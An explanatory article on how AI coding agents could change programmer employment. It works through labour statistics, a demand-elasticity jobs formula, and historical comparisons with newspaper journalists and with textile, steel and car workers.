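# Automation of software engineering work and the employment outlook for programmers

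## What programmers do and how automation changes the number of jobs

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. In the 2020s, companies began to hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence. They first used coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a person writes. They later adopted coding agents, which carry out a programming task over many steps, running and correcting their own code. AI tools now write much of the code at many software companies.

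Some people expect automation to leave companies needing far fewer programmers. Others expect cheaper software to increase demand so much that programmer employment holds steady or grows. Earlier technologies have had both effects on other occupations. The outcome depends on how much of the job the technology does and how much more people buy once the product gets cheaper.

### From a request to running software

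Suppose an insurance company wants its customers to file claims from their phones. Before anyone writes code, somebody has to decide what the app should do, such as which photographs the claims staff need, who may see medical details, and what happens when the connection drops halfway. The next step is design, which here means deciding how the app will exchange data with a claims system that may be twenty years old. Programmers write the code in pieces, along with tests, which are small programs that check whether each piece works as it should. They also debug, which means finding the causes of faults. When a piece seems finished, its author submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code, and a colleague reads it and asks for corrections, a step called code review. The company then releases the app and maintains it for as long as anyone uses it, because phones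 and laws change and customers find faults that nobody tested for.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a page of the US government's guide to occupations, describes much the same sequence. Developers first ask how the customer plans to use the software, and after release they upgrade and maintain it.

Writing code takes up less than a third of the working week, though the share depends on what counts as coding. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities. Coding took about 11 percent of their time, communication and meetings 12, debugging 9, designing new systems 6 and code review 5. The rest went to work such as security compliance, customer support and documentation. The 11 percent is on the low side. The list counts tidying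 up old code and writing tests separately from coding, Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time, and only 8 percent of the developers who received the survey completed it.

Broader definitions give higher numbers. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reports in its survey *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* that developers spend 32 percent of the week writing or improving code, 19 percent on maintenance and 12 percent on testing. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, 21 developers estimated that they spent 29 percent of their week writing code, 17 percent in meetings, 14 percent debugging and 10 percent running tests. These are all developers' own estimates, but 30 percent seems a fair round number for time spent writing code.

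A field study by Xia and colleagues, which *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites, covered 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58 percent of their time understanding existing programs. This time overlaps with all the activities above, since a developer who is fixing a fault mostly reads. Senior developers spent much less time on this than juniors did.

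By late 2026 a coding agent can take a request in plain English, find the relevant parts of an existing program, write the change, run the tests and fix what fails. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, respondents estimated that agents wrote about 47 percent of their code in full. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, studied seven months of sessions with its own coding agent and found that users shifted from debugging towards deploying and running finished code. People from other major occupations succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did.

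### Two occupations in the statistics

US statistics split programmers into two occupations, computer programmers and software developers, though everyday speech uses "programmers" for both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes computer programmers as people who write, modify and test code, and turn other people's designs into instructions a computer can follow. Software developers work out what users need, design the program, plan how its pieces fit together and keep it running. The two occupations overlap, since some developers write all their own code and in some businesses computer programmers also do design work.

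The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 92,230 computer programmers and 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, or about eighteen developers for every computer programmer. Median annual pay was $100,390 for computer programmers and $135,980 for developers.

These headcounts leave out the self-employed. The government's occupation guide includes them and counts 1,717,800 developer jobs in 2025 and 121,200 computer programmer jobs in 2024. The 29,000 difference between this programmer figure and the headcount above does not measure a one-year loss, because about 7,000 of it comes from the self-employed and the rest reflects both a later date and a different counting method.

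The distinction matters because AI tools are strongest at writing code, the task that defines the smaller occupation. According to the guide, writing code is not developers' "primary responsibility", though the time surveys suggest that many of them still spend more of their week on it than on any other task.

### The arithmetic of jobs

The number of jobs in an occupation equals its output multiplied by the labour needed per unit. Automation reduces the labour per unit. If output stayed the same, jobs would fall in proportion, so automating half the work would halve the number of jobs.

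Automation usually raises output, because less labour per unit makes the product cheaper and people buy more of it. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Buyers respond strongly at an elasticity of 1.5 and weakly at 0.5.

Assume for now that the price of software follows its labour cost exactly. Let productivity, meaning output per hour of work, rise by a factor *g*, and call the elasticity *e*. Labour per unit falls to 1/*g* of its old level and so does the price. Purchases grow by a factor of *g* to the power *e*. Multiplying purchases by labour per unit gives the change in jobs:

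jobs multiply by *g*^(*e* − 1)

If 100 programmers produce 100 programs a year and their productivity doubles, each program takes half a year of one person's work and sells for half the price. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, customers buy 2^1.5 times as many programs, or 283. Making them takes 141 programmers, so employment rises by 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 141 programs, which take 71 programmers to make, so employment falls by 29 percent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, customers buy 200 programs and employment stays at 100.

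However, AI that did all the coding and nothing else would not double productivity. If writing code takes 30 of every 100 hours and AI removes those hours, the same work takes 70 hours, so productivity rises by a factor of 100/70, or about 1.43. Jobs then rise by about 20 percent with the elasticity of 1.5 and fall by about 16 percent with the elasticity of 0.5. The table repeats this calculation for a narrow and a wide definition of the hours that AI removes.

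| Hours removed | Productivity | Jobs, elasticity 1.5 | Jobs, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (coding new features, Kumar and colleagues) | × 1.12 | +6% | −6% |
| 30% (writing code, round figure) | × 1.43 | +20% | −16% |
| 53% (writing code, debugging and running tests, the 21 developers) | × 2.14 | +46% | −32% |

Better AI makes the change in the number of programming jobs larger, whether it is a gain or a loss, and the elasticity of demand for software determines which it is. People who agree about what coding agents will be able to do can therefore still disagree about whether there will be more programmers.

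The assumption that doubling productivity halves the price favours the optimistic case. Software companies also pay for computing power, sales staff and offices, which productivity gains in programming do not make cheaper. If programmers' labour is 60 percent of the cost of a program and productivity doubles, the cost falls by 30 percent instead of half. With the elasticity of 1.5, purchases then grow by only 71 percent, and since each program takes half the labour, jobs fall by 15 percent, compared with the 41 percent rise in the earlier example. With these numbers, employment would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 1.9. A company that keeps part of the saving as profit also weakens the effect on demand.

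Much software also has no price of its own. Software publishers employ only about 10 percent of US developers, while finance and insurance employ 11 percent and manufacturers 8 percent. For a bank's own developers, the "price" is what a project costs the bank, and the elasticity depends on how many shelved projects managers would approve if each one cost less. That is harder to observe than a product's sales. The elasticity can also fall as buyers get all they want, as eventually happened with cotton cloth. Demand can also grow for reasons other than price. The guide expects developers to benefit from the spread of AI products and connected devices and from spending on computer security.

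### Why a job can outlast one of its tasks

The 30 percent example removes the coding hours and leaves the other 70 percent unchanged. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue for a version of this view. They describe software work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses the middle layer and leaves the outer two in place. They add that better AI alone will not compress the outer layers. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes the reason as accountability, since engineers must spend time understanding the system as long as their team has to make the decisions and answer for what it delivers.

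There is decent evidence that speeding up coding does not speed up software production by as much. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the study could compare changes at adopters with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. Coding productivity rose with both assistants and agents, but only part of the gain carried through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the code came back for revision. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026), from a publisher for engineering managers, gives a cruder measure of the same gap, with 741 percent more code written and 20 percent more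 releases. If releases are the output that counts, the productivity factor in the formula is 1.2, and jobs rise by about 10 percent or fall by about 9 percent. Using the 741 percent figure instead would be a serious mistake, and headlines about how much code AI writes make it an easy one.

The outer layers may be less secure than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because companies are already using AI in them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45 percent of respondents, and 47 percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 14 percent reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. Some of these companies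 are probably acting in haste, but a company that learns to trust automatic review will have removed the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton measured. The argument from accountability is stronger, since someone has to answer for the insurer's app however good the agent is, but it supports fewer jobs because answering for a program takes fewer people than reading every line of it.

The effect of automation on jobs also depends on how employers divide tasks among workers. For example, two firms might each have ten people and spend 30 percent of all hours writing code. At the first, everyone spends 30 percent of their time coding. At the second, three people code full time and the other seven do everything else. If AI takes over the coding, everyone at the first firm has a lighter week, and the firm may well fill the time with projects it had put off. The second firm has three people with nothing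 to do. The same loss of hours therefore eliminates specialists' jobs but only part of generalists' work. Computer programmers are closer to the specialists and software developers to the generalists. In its guide, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects companies to automate repetitive programming tasks and shift some of the more skilled ones to developers.

### What exposure measures

Researchers who study AI and work often start by scoring occupations for exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. Programmers score near the top. The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* describes an exercise that scored 2,087 work activities and placed about three-quarters of computer and mathematical employment in the most exposed quarter.

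A high score can mean opposite things for a worker. Automating use means that AI does a task in the worker's place. In complementary use, AI helps the worker do the task. A developer who hands over a whole feature to an agent is making automating use of AI, and one who asks an assistant to explain an error message is making complementary use. The developers in the JetBrains survey do a good deal of both: besides the 47 percent that agents wrote in full, they wrote about 38 percent of their code themselves with some AI assistance. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent with the purely manual code, because respondents chose from ranges.)

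In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five outside sources to rank occupations relative to one another in four groups, from low to very high exposure. Three of the sources estimate what AI could do in each occupation, and two use records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The agency warns that the categories do not forecast employment or distinguish between AI automating work and AI helping workers do it. It also lists limits that matter a lot for software. The three estimates assume AI no newer than mid-2023, before coding agents were in wide use. All five sources also treat tasks as independent of one another, so they miss effects such as faster coding creating more code to review.

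Even a perfect exposure score would supply only one input to the jobs formula, the hours that AI might remove, and would not measure the elasticity. A highly exposed occupation can therefore still grow, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth from 2024 to 2034 in all four of the Upjohn exercise's exposure quarters. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) also notes from past experience that new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing the demand for it.

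### Shrinking without dismissals

An employer that needs fewer programmers can stop replacing those who leave, which is less expensive than dismissing people. When a company dismisses programmers, it has to pay severance, the remaining staff lose morale, and it loses the knowledge of its systems that makes AI tools useful. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which AI slowed hiring but did not increase separations, meaning departures by dismissal or by choice.

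Official figures give an idea of how fast this could work. In the guide, the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups developers with software testers, 1.9 million jobs in all, and expects about 106,100 openings a year over the decade to 2035. Roughly 18,500 of these come from growth. The other 87,600 or so, about 4.5 percent of all the jobs, replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers left all of these replacement openings unfilled, the occupation would shrink by 16 percent, the loss in the 30 percent example, in about four years without anyone losing a job. If employers filled half of them, it would take about eight years. The true pace would probably be a little slower, because people are less likely to leave their jobs when openings are scarce. A single firm can shrink faster than the occupation, since it also loses people to other firms.

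Adjusting this way mainly hurts entrants, the people who would have joined the occupation after a technology arrived. Incumbents, those already in the occupation at that point, mostly stay in their jobs. Entrants find fewer openings, and they do not appear in layoff counts because they never had the jobs. To shrink an occupation by 4.5 percent in a year through departures alone, employers must stop hiring entirely.

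An occupation can still have openings while it declines, however. The guide projects that the number of computer programmers will fall by 7,200 between 2024 and 2034, with about 5,500 openings every year, all to replace people who leave.

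## Newspaper journalists after the internet

In *AI's Dial-Up Era*, a November 2025 essay on the website Wreflection, Nowfal Khadar, a technology writer who has worked at Amazon, compares programmers with the journalists of 1995. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had asked whether there will be more or fewer software engineers in five years, and Khadar suggests asking the same about journalists in 1995. A forecaster then might well have predicted more of them, since the internet would let a reporter reach the whole world. In Khadar's account, that forecast was right for about ten years and then wrong. There are now fewer newspapers and fewer journalists, but people produce more journalism than ever because bloggers, YouTubers and newsletter writers, whom nobody calls journalists, do much of the work.

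He expects programming to change in the same way. For example, a restaurant owner who would never have paid developers $100,000 for a custom program will make one with AI, without claiming to be a software engineer.

If Khadar is right, strong demand for software may not protect programmers. The jobs formula assumes that more use of a product means more sales, and that more sales support more workers. People have consumed plenty of news since 1995, yet US newspaper jobs have fallen by more than 80 percent. Khadar also draws on the economist James Bessen's histories of textile, steel and car workers, but those industries changed because machines made workers more productive, which is not what happened to reporters.

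### Newsroom jobs since 1990

The ten good years are hard to find in the newspaper figures. The Pew Research Center publishes a yearly count of newsroom staff at daily papers, compiled by an editors' association. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* covers everyone who works for a newspaper publisher, including printers and advertising staff.

| Year | Newsroom staff at daily papers (Pew) | All jobs at newspaper publishers (Bureau of Labor Statistics) |
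|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 55,700 | 490,600 |
| 1995 | 55,000 | 467,100 |
| 2000 | 56,400 | 459,000 |
| 2006 | 55,000 | 377,600 |
| 2010 | 41,600 | 266,600 |
| 2014 | 32,900 | 210,900 |
| 2025 | no figure | 82,200 |

Newsrooms did grow before the web, from 45,000 people in 1978 to 56,900 in 1989, but then stayed about the same size until 2006. Khadar may be closer to the truth about journalism outside newspapers. In official figures from infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016), jobs in internet publishing and broadcasting rose from about 30,000 in 1990 to nearly 198,000 in 2016. But that category includes every kind of job at every kind of online publisher, so it is a poor guide to the number of reporters.

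A flat decade followed by a collapse is arguably a more worrying precedent for programmers than the one Khadar describes. Newsroom employment held up until 2006, so a 1995 warning that the web would empty newsrooms would have looked wrong for eleven years. Daily papers then lost 11,100 newsroom staff between 2007 and 2009, about a fifth of the total. The recession added to the losses, but the jobs did not return when the economy recovered.

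Publishers seem to have protected their newsrooms at first. Between 1995 and 2006 they cut about 90,000 jobs of all kinds while daily newsrooms stayed the same size, so most of the early losses probably came in departments such as printing and advertising sales.

Pew's broader count of reporters, editors, photographers and videographers in newspapers, broadcasting and online news fell from about 114,000 in 2008 to 85,000 in 2020, with most of the loss before 2014. Newspaper jobs fell from 71,000 to 31,000, while jobs at outlets that had only ever published online grew from 7,400 to 18,000. These outlets therefore added roughly one job for every four that newspapers lost. Employment at television stations stayed at around 28,000 throughout.

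Medill, the journalism school at Northwestern University, counted nearly 42,000 working journalists in its yearly survey of local news (Fortune, 2025). Newspapers employed 29 percent of them, or about 12,000, down from 71 percent two decades earlier. Medill's total is far below Pew's 85,000, probably because Medill uses a narrower definition, so the percentages are safer to compare than the headcounts. The advocacy group Rebuild Local News, in its *Local Journalist Index* (2026), estimates that the US has 7.8 local journalists for every 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002.

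Newspapers employed 78,800 people in all kinds of jobs in December 2025, 8 percent fewer than a year before, according to *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* (2026) by the former Washington Post journalist Chris Mooney, on the newsletter ReportEarth. The Post then laid off more than 300 journalists in early 2026. The decline may have paused after that, since Vertical IQ's industry summary *Newspaper Publishers* shows employment rising slightly in the first seven months of 2026. This does not look like a turning point, because the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), an article on Medill's latest report, counts 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026 and describes severe layoffs at the big newspaper chains in late summer.

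### Where the money went

The internet hurt newspaper journalists by reducing newspapers' income. It automated very little reporting, so somebody still had to attend the council meeting, phone the mayor's office and check the budget.

Newspapers sold news to readers and the readers' attention to advertisers, who supplied most of their revenue. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) reports that in 2000 newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion, about 18 percent of the total, from selling papers. Around 40 percent of the advertising money, or a third of all revenue, came from classifieds, the small ads for used cars, apartments and jobs.

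Someone who advertised a used car in a newspaper wanted buyers, not coverage of the school board, but the profit on the ad helped pay the reporter who covered it. Craigslist, a website that started in San Francisco in 1995, carried the same kinds of ads, mostly for free. Its sellers attracted buyers, who in turn attracted more sellers. Larger advertisers, which had bought display ads alongside the articles, could later advertise on Google and Facebook instead. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell to $26 billion by 2010.

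Newspapers were unlikely to replace the missing $23 billion by charging readers more. Readers would have had to pay about three times as much as they did in 2000, while the web gave them plenty to read for free. Even now, fewer than one in five Americans pay for news, according to the Local News Initiative.

The price of news fell to almost zero and people used much more of it, but the extra use brought publishers little money. A high elasticity of demand helps workers only when somebody pays for the additional output.

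Newspapers that lost advertising then cut staff. The cuts made the papers worse and drove readers away, leaving a smaller audience to sell to the remaining advertisers. Similarly, Australia's competition regulator concluded in 2019 that falling advertising revenue appeared to have left some media businesses less able to fund journalism, according to *Layoffs, Inequity and COVID-19* (2020), a study of journalism jobs in Australia.

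Donors and governments have paid a small part of the cost of journalism. Mooney reports that Illinois gave newspapers more than $4 million in tax credits in a year to hire or keep over 250 journalists. He also describes a survey by the political scientist Danny Hayes in which 18 percent of Michigan respondents regularly got news from Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit outlet founded in 2011.

### What Craigslist did to newspaper staff

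Newspapers had several problems at once in the 2000s, including faster internet connections and a recession, so national figures cannot show how many jobs were lost because advertising fell. Djourelova and colleagues isolated the effect of losing classified advertising by using the gradual spread of Craigslist. The site served only the San Francisco area until 2000, then added local versions, reaching 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. It carried no news or display ads, so when it came to a county, the local paper lost classified advertising and little else changed.

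The researchers digitised yearbooks that listed staff at more than 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010. They compared changes at each paper after Craigslist arrived in its county with changes over the same years at papers in places the site had not reached. About 45 percent of the papers never faced a local Craigslist. The comparison would mislead if Craigslist had picked places where newspapers were already in trouble. It went first to counties with more people and better internet access, but after the researchers adjusted for both, the timing of its arrival was unrelated to the papers' circulation or staffing. Staff numbers at the two groups of papers had also followed similar paths before the site arrived.

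After Craigslist arrived, papers cut about 1.2 jobs on average, or 6 percent of the 21 or so that the yearbooks listed for a typical paper. Papers that had employed a dedicated classified-ad manager, a sign that they relied on those ads, cut about 14 percent, while the rest made no measurable cuts.

These percentages describe managers and editors better than they describe reporters. Daily papers had around 55,000 newsroom staff, an average of more than 35 per paper, so a yearbook entry that lists 21 jobs for a whole paper must leave out most reporters.

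Newspapers that relied on classifieds cut 23 percent of their advertising managers and 9 percent of their news executives and editors. They cut about a quarter of politics editor positions but kept their sports and entertainment editors. They printed as many pages as before, which suggests that each remaining editor had more work. In the 2021 version of the study, articles naming the state's members of Congress or candidates fell by about 30 percent. Coverage of national party leaders held up, probably because newspapers could take it from wire services. A later, smaller estimate, reported by Butts (2025) in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, is a 12 percent fall for politicians in local congressional races.

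Circulation per resident fell by about 4 percent at the papers that relied on classifieds as readers reacted to the thinner coverage. The readers who left were mainly interested in the news pages. Martin told Butts that "they weren't subscribing in order to look for used cars". These readers did not make up the difference with more news online, on television or on the radio.

In an earlier study of the same rollout, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, Seamans and Zhu (2013) examined prices by comparing papers according to how much they relied on classifieds. Those that relied on them heavily cut their classified rates by 20.7 percent, raised subscription prices by 3.3 percent and lost 4.4 percent of their circulation, according to The Week's *Craigslist took nearly $1 billion a year away from dying newspapers*. Djourelova and colleagues found nearly the same fall in circulation but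 no clear rise in subscription prices, so it is uncertain whether papers tried to recover the money from readers.

This is good evidence that journalists lose jobs when advertisers leave, but Craigslist accounts for only a small part of the collapse. NYU Stern's *Professor Robert Seamans' research on the impact of Craigslist* (2016) estimates that newspapers lost $5 billion to the site between 2000 and 2007, or about $700 million a year. Their advertising revenue in 2000 alone was $49 billion. Daily newsrooms shrank by 26 percent between 2000 and 2010, far more than the 6 percent average effect of Craigslist. The comparison between counties also cannot detect losses that hit every paper at once, such as display advertising moving to Google and Facebook. Craigslist's arrival did not reduce the number of newspapers in a county.

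### Who lost their jobs and where they went

Midcareer workers lost the most jobs. According to Pew Research Center's *Decade-long decline in newsroom employment hit midcareer workers the hardest* (2020), the number of newsroom workers aged 35 to 54 fell by 42 percent between 2008 and 2018, and their share of all staff fell from about half to about a third. Newsrooms employed 114,000 people in 2008, so this age group lost roughly 24,000 jobs, most of the total loss.

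People aged 35 to 54 in 2018 had been 25 to 44 in 2008, so this age group also shrank when young journalists left the profession, and employers did not necessarily single it out for dismissal. Newcomers could still get in, though often not into good jobs. *Layoffs, Inequity and COVID-19* cites research, using 2017 data, which found that journalism jobs internationally went mostly to young, inexperienced people who moved around a lot. The current worry about programmers is closer to the reverse, that employers will keep experienced staff and stop hiring newcomers.

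Mooney points out in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2024* (2025) that official newspaper employment figures omit self-employed writers. A reporter who quits to run a profitable newsletter therefore appears in them only as a lost job.

Mooney moved into university teaching and writes a newsletter. Molly Parker, formerly an investigative reporter at the Southern Illinoisan, teaches at a university and writes for a nonprofit news service. Anna Spies entered journalism in the mid-2000s, when the industry was already collapsing, and left for technology startups around 2015. Spies became a software engineer several years later, after moving across the world and attending a coding bootcamp. All three still write in public, so they have probably done better than most former journalists.

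Khadar concedes in a footnote that independent creators do much of the new work for free, or for far less than news organisations used to pay. Spies likewise writes that millions of bloggers earn much less than a famous correspondent such as Christiane Amanpour. Neither gives figures, but the claim is plausible because anyone can start a blog and readers can choose among millions of them. This makes Khadar's forecast less reassuring for programmers. He predicts that more people will do software work, but not that more people will make a living from it. A restaurant owner who makes software, for example, still earns money from the restaurant.

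### How well the comparison fits programmers

In *On Facing Extinction (Again)*, a reply to Khadar, Spies accepts most of the parallel but objects that it leaves out the loss of expertise. Newspapers used to employ fact checkers and subject specialists, but many of those jobs had disappeared before Spies arrived. Software teams also have specialists, in areas such as security, user support and documentation. Spies fears that these specialists will survive only at a few giant technology companies, and that people will stop expecting software to work well. Highly paid senior engineers would become much rarer, and the well-paid jobs that bootcamp graduates could get a few years ago would require far more expertise.

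The Craigslist evidence partly supports this fear. When money ran short, managers cut coverage of local politics, which was expensive and which few readers had bought the paper for. The software equivalent would be work that buyers cannot easily judge beforehand, such as security testing and code review. Many companies already leave some code review to AI agents.

But poor software is easier to notice than poor reporting. If an insurer's app loses claims or leaks medical records, customers complain and regulators investigate. If a newspaper stops covering the council, its readers may never learn about a corrupt contract that a reporter would have found. Businesses that depend on their software therefore have a stronger reason to keep paying for quality than newspaper owners had, though a restaurant owner can live with a few bugs. Spies also thinks the loss would do society less harm, since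 a democracy needs a free press more than it needs apps, and hopes that cheap software will give people an alternative to products that large companies have made worse.

Whether amateurs' work replaces that of professionals is harder to settle. In local news it has been a poor replacement, but an amateur product can take customers away without being as good. Medill's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) found that digital sites come nowhere near making up for the lost newspapers and jobs, and that almost all of them are in metropolitan areas. Yet in a Medill survey reported by Poynter, a journalism institute, people without local news turned to social media feeds, influencers and gossip, and did not think they were missing anything.

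Whether software that customers build themselves takes work from programmers depends on what the customers would have done otherwise. If a restaurant owner builds a program they would never have paid $100,000 for, nobody loses work. But if the owner cancels a monthly subscription to a standard inventory program after building a replacement, a software company loses revenue. Similarly, someone in accounting at a large firm might build a reporting tool instead of asking the development team for it. Coding agents make this realistic even for people who are not programmers. Spies still expects most people to use software made by others, just as most people read journalism by others, and guesses that many more people will make software than are employed as developers today.

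The best argument against the comparison is that the people who pay for software want the software itself. Advertisers paid for journalism to reach readers, and left when they found a cheaper way. An insurer pays developers because it needs a system to process claims, and will go on needing one. Many developers work for organisations that, like the insurer, use the programs themselves.

The two shocks also differ in what they reduce. Newspapers lost their revenue, while a story took about as much work as before. AI reduces the work that goes into a program but not the money customers have to spend on it. The newspaper collapse therefore can't be used to estimate the elasticity of demand for software, and it is not evidence against a high one. At Amazon, Khadar saw thousands of ideas go unfunded because there were too few engineers to build them, which suggests that the elasticity might be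 high.

This argument supports continued demand for software more than continued demand for programmers. The insurer wants a working claims system and may be no more attached to its developers than the car seller was to the newspaper. If three engineers with coding agents can do what ten engineers did before, the insurer can keep its software budget and spend more of it on AI services. Jobs for the other seven would then depend on whether the insurer had enough further projects.

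Google and Facebook pay their developers largely out of advertising, including the kind newspapers lost, so a newspaper-style collapse could happen there if advertisers found cheaper alternatives.

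## Textile, steel and car workers over two centuries

Machines reduced the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, a ton of steel or a car, as coding agents do for software. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) followed these three American industries over as much as two centuries. In each one, employment grew for decades while productivity rose, then fell while productivity kept rising. Bessen argues that this happened because price cuts brought in many new purchases at first and very few later.

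### The rise and fall of jobs

American mills adopted the power loom in 1814. Steelmakers adopted the Bessemer process, a cheap way to make steel in bulk, in 1856, and Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. Production and employment then grew rapidly in each industry. Bessen's early counts of cotton and steel workers come from Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966). The 2011 figures are Bessen's own and use slightly different industry definitions.

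| Year | Cotton textile workers | Iron and steel workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| 1860 | 122,000 | 43,000 |
| 1900 | 303,000 | 222,000 |
| 1920 | 450,000 | 460,000 |
| 1950 | 350,000 | 550,000 |
| 2011 | 16,000 | 100,000 |

Cotton jobs peaked around 1920 and steel jobs around 1950. According to Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), cotton workers' output per hour rose nearly 30-fold in the nineteenth century, while cloth consumption rose 100-fold. Those increases alone would have required a little over three times as many mill workers. Employment grew far more than that, probably because the mills also took over work from households and from British mills.

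Car jobs held up longer. The Department of Energy's *Fact #570* (2009) lists 924,000 workers at vehicle and parts makers in 1990, 1.13 million in 2000 and 926,000 in 2005. Growth had slowed long before the peak, and Singleton (1992) blamed the slowdown on foreign competition and on strong productivity growth combined with only moderate growth in demand. Automation probably explains little of the fall after 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturing Employment*, all the net job losses came from the three Detroit carmakers cutting their American production by 3 million vehicles.

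Foreign competition also makes it harder to tell how many textile and steel jobs were lost to automation. Between 1950 and 2011, textile mills lost 334,000 production jobs and steelworks lost 450,000. Bessen's 2017 draft of *Automation and Jobs* attributes 71 percent of the textile losses and 80 percent of the steel losses to productivity growing faster than demand. After 1995, productivity explains only about a third of the textile losses. Imported clothing hurt the mills more than imported cloth did, because American clothing factories had been the mills' customers.

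### From one set of clothes to a full closet

Bessen writes that in the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing. Cloth was expensive, and many families made it at home. When the price fell, people bought more cloth to make clothes. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts did little to increase sales.

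In Bessen's model, cloth has many possible uses, and people buy it for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When the price is high, they buy for only a few uses, so a price cut that adds a few more raises purchases by a large percentage. When the price is low, they already buy for nearly every use, and the same cut adds little. Bessen shows mathematically that, for several common distributions of value across uses, the price elasticity of demand is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low prices. Employment therefore first rises and then falls as productivity improves and the price drops.

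This explanation does not depend on automation speeding up. Output per hour in cotton grew by about 3 percent a year both while mills were hiring and while they were cutting jobs.

### Estimating the change in elasticity

Bessen compared Americans' annual consumption of cloth, steel and vehicles per person, including imports, with output per hour. Bessen used output per hour in place of price because the price records are shorter, more erratic and, for cars, missing. In a competitive market, the price should fall as output per hour rises. The records broadly support this for cotton and steel, though steel prices diverged from the pattern after 1974.

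The curve that Bessen fitted to these data, in its simplest version, is:

consumption per person = γ × Φ((ln *A* + μ) / σ)

Here *A* is output per hour and γ is the most that people would consume if the good were almost free. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and its value is the share of that maximum which people consume at each level of productivity. μ sets where the rise happens, and σ measures how widely the good's uses differ in value. The elasticity at any date is the percentage increase in consumption for each 1 percent increase in output per hour.

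| | Cotton | Steel | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, per year | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 1.4% (1910–2007) |
| Elasticity at the start | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Elasticity at the end | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
| Share of maximum consumption when elasticity reached 1 | about 24% | about 52% | about 70% |

Dividing predicted consumption by output per worker gives predicted employment, which closely follows the actual rise and fall except during the Depression, the Second World War and the recent decades of heavy imports.

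The direction of the change is much more certain than the individual figures, which Bessen calls very rough. Bessen acknowledges in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* that the 1910 car estimate rests partly on a production figure from Wikipedia. Incomes rose along with productivity, so higher pay may explain some of the growth in demand that seems to come from lower prices. Bessen argues that prices mattered more, because income per person rose 30-fold between 1810 and 2011 while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold. The three industries were also among the most successful of their time, so a sample that included products with small markets might show fewer long booms.

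Bessen does not report the last row of the table, but it follows from the fitted curves. The elasticity for cotton fell to 1 when Americans were each buying about 32 yards of cloth a year, compared with an eventual maximum of 133. The curve implies that after that point, each gain in productivity reduced the hours of mill work per resident. The number of mill jobs still kept pace with the population until about 1920, probably in part because shorter working hours meant mills needed more people for the same work. The population was growing fast. Lebergott notes that in the 1880s alone, more than 6 million immigrants arrived in a country of about 50 million. Even so, the cotton curve suggests that automation can start to remove more work than lower prices create while much of an industry's potential demand is still unmet.

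### What happened to the hand-loom weavers

Total employment can grow while workers with a particular skill are ruined. Britain's hand-loom weavers are the best-known example. In the 1780s factories greatly increased the supply of yarn, and turning it into cloth required many more weavers. Their earnings rose, and the 1790s became their "golden age". Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that these high earnings helped to end it, because they meant even an inefficient power loom could save enough money to be worth developing. The power loom then made the weavers' skills much less valuable.

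According to Acemoglu and Johnson in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid weavers lost their livelihoods within a few decades. A smaller number of power-loom workers replaced them, earning lower wages in dangerous conditions. Economic historians still dispute what happened to average wages in the period, but they agree that weavers' livelihoods collapsed. Wages in general eventually rose with productivity, though by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime.

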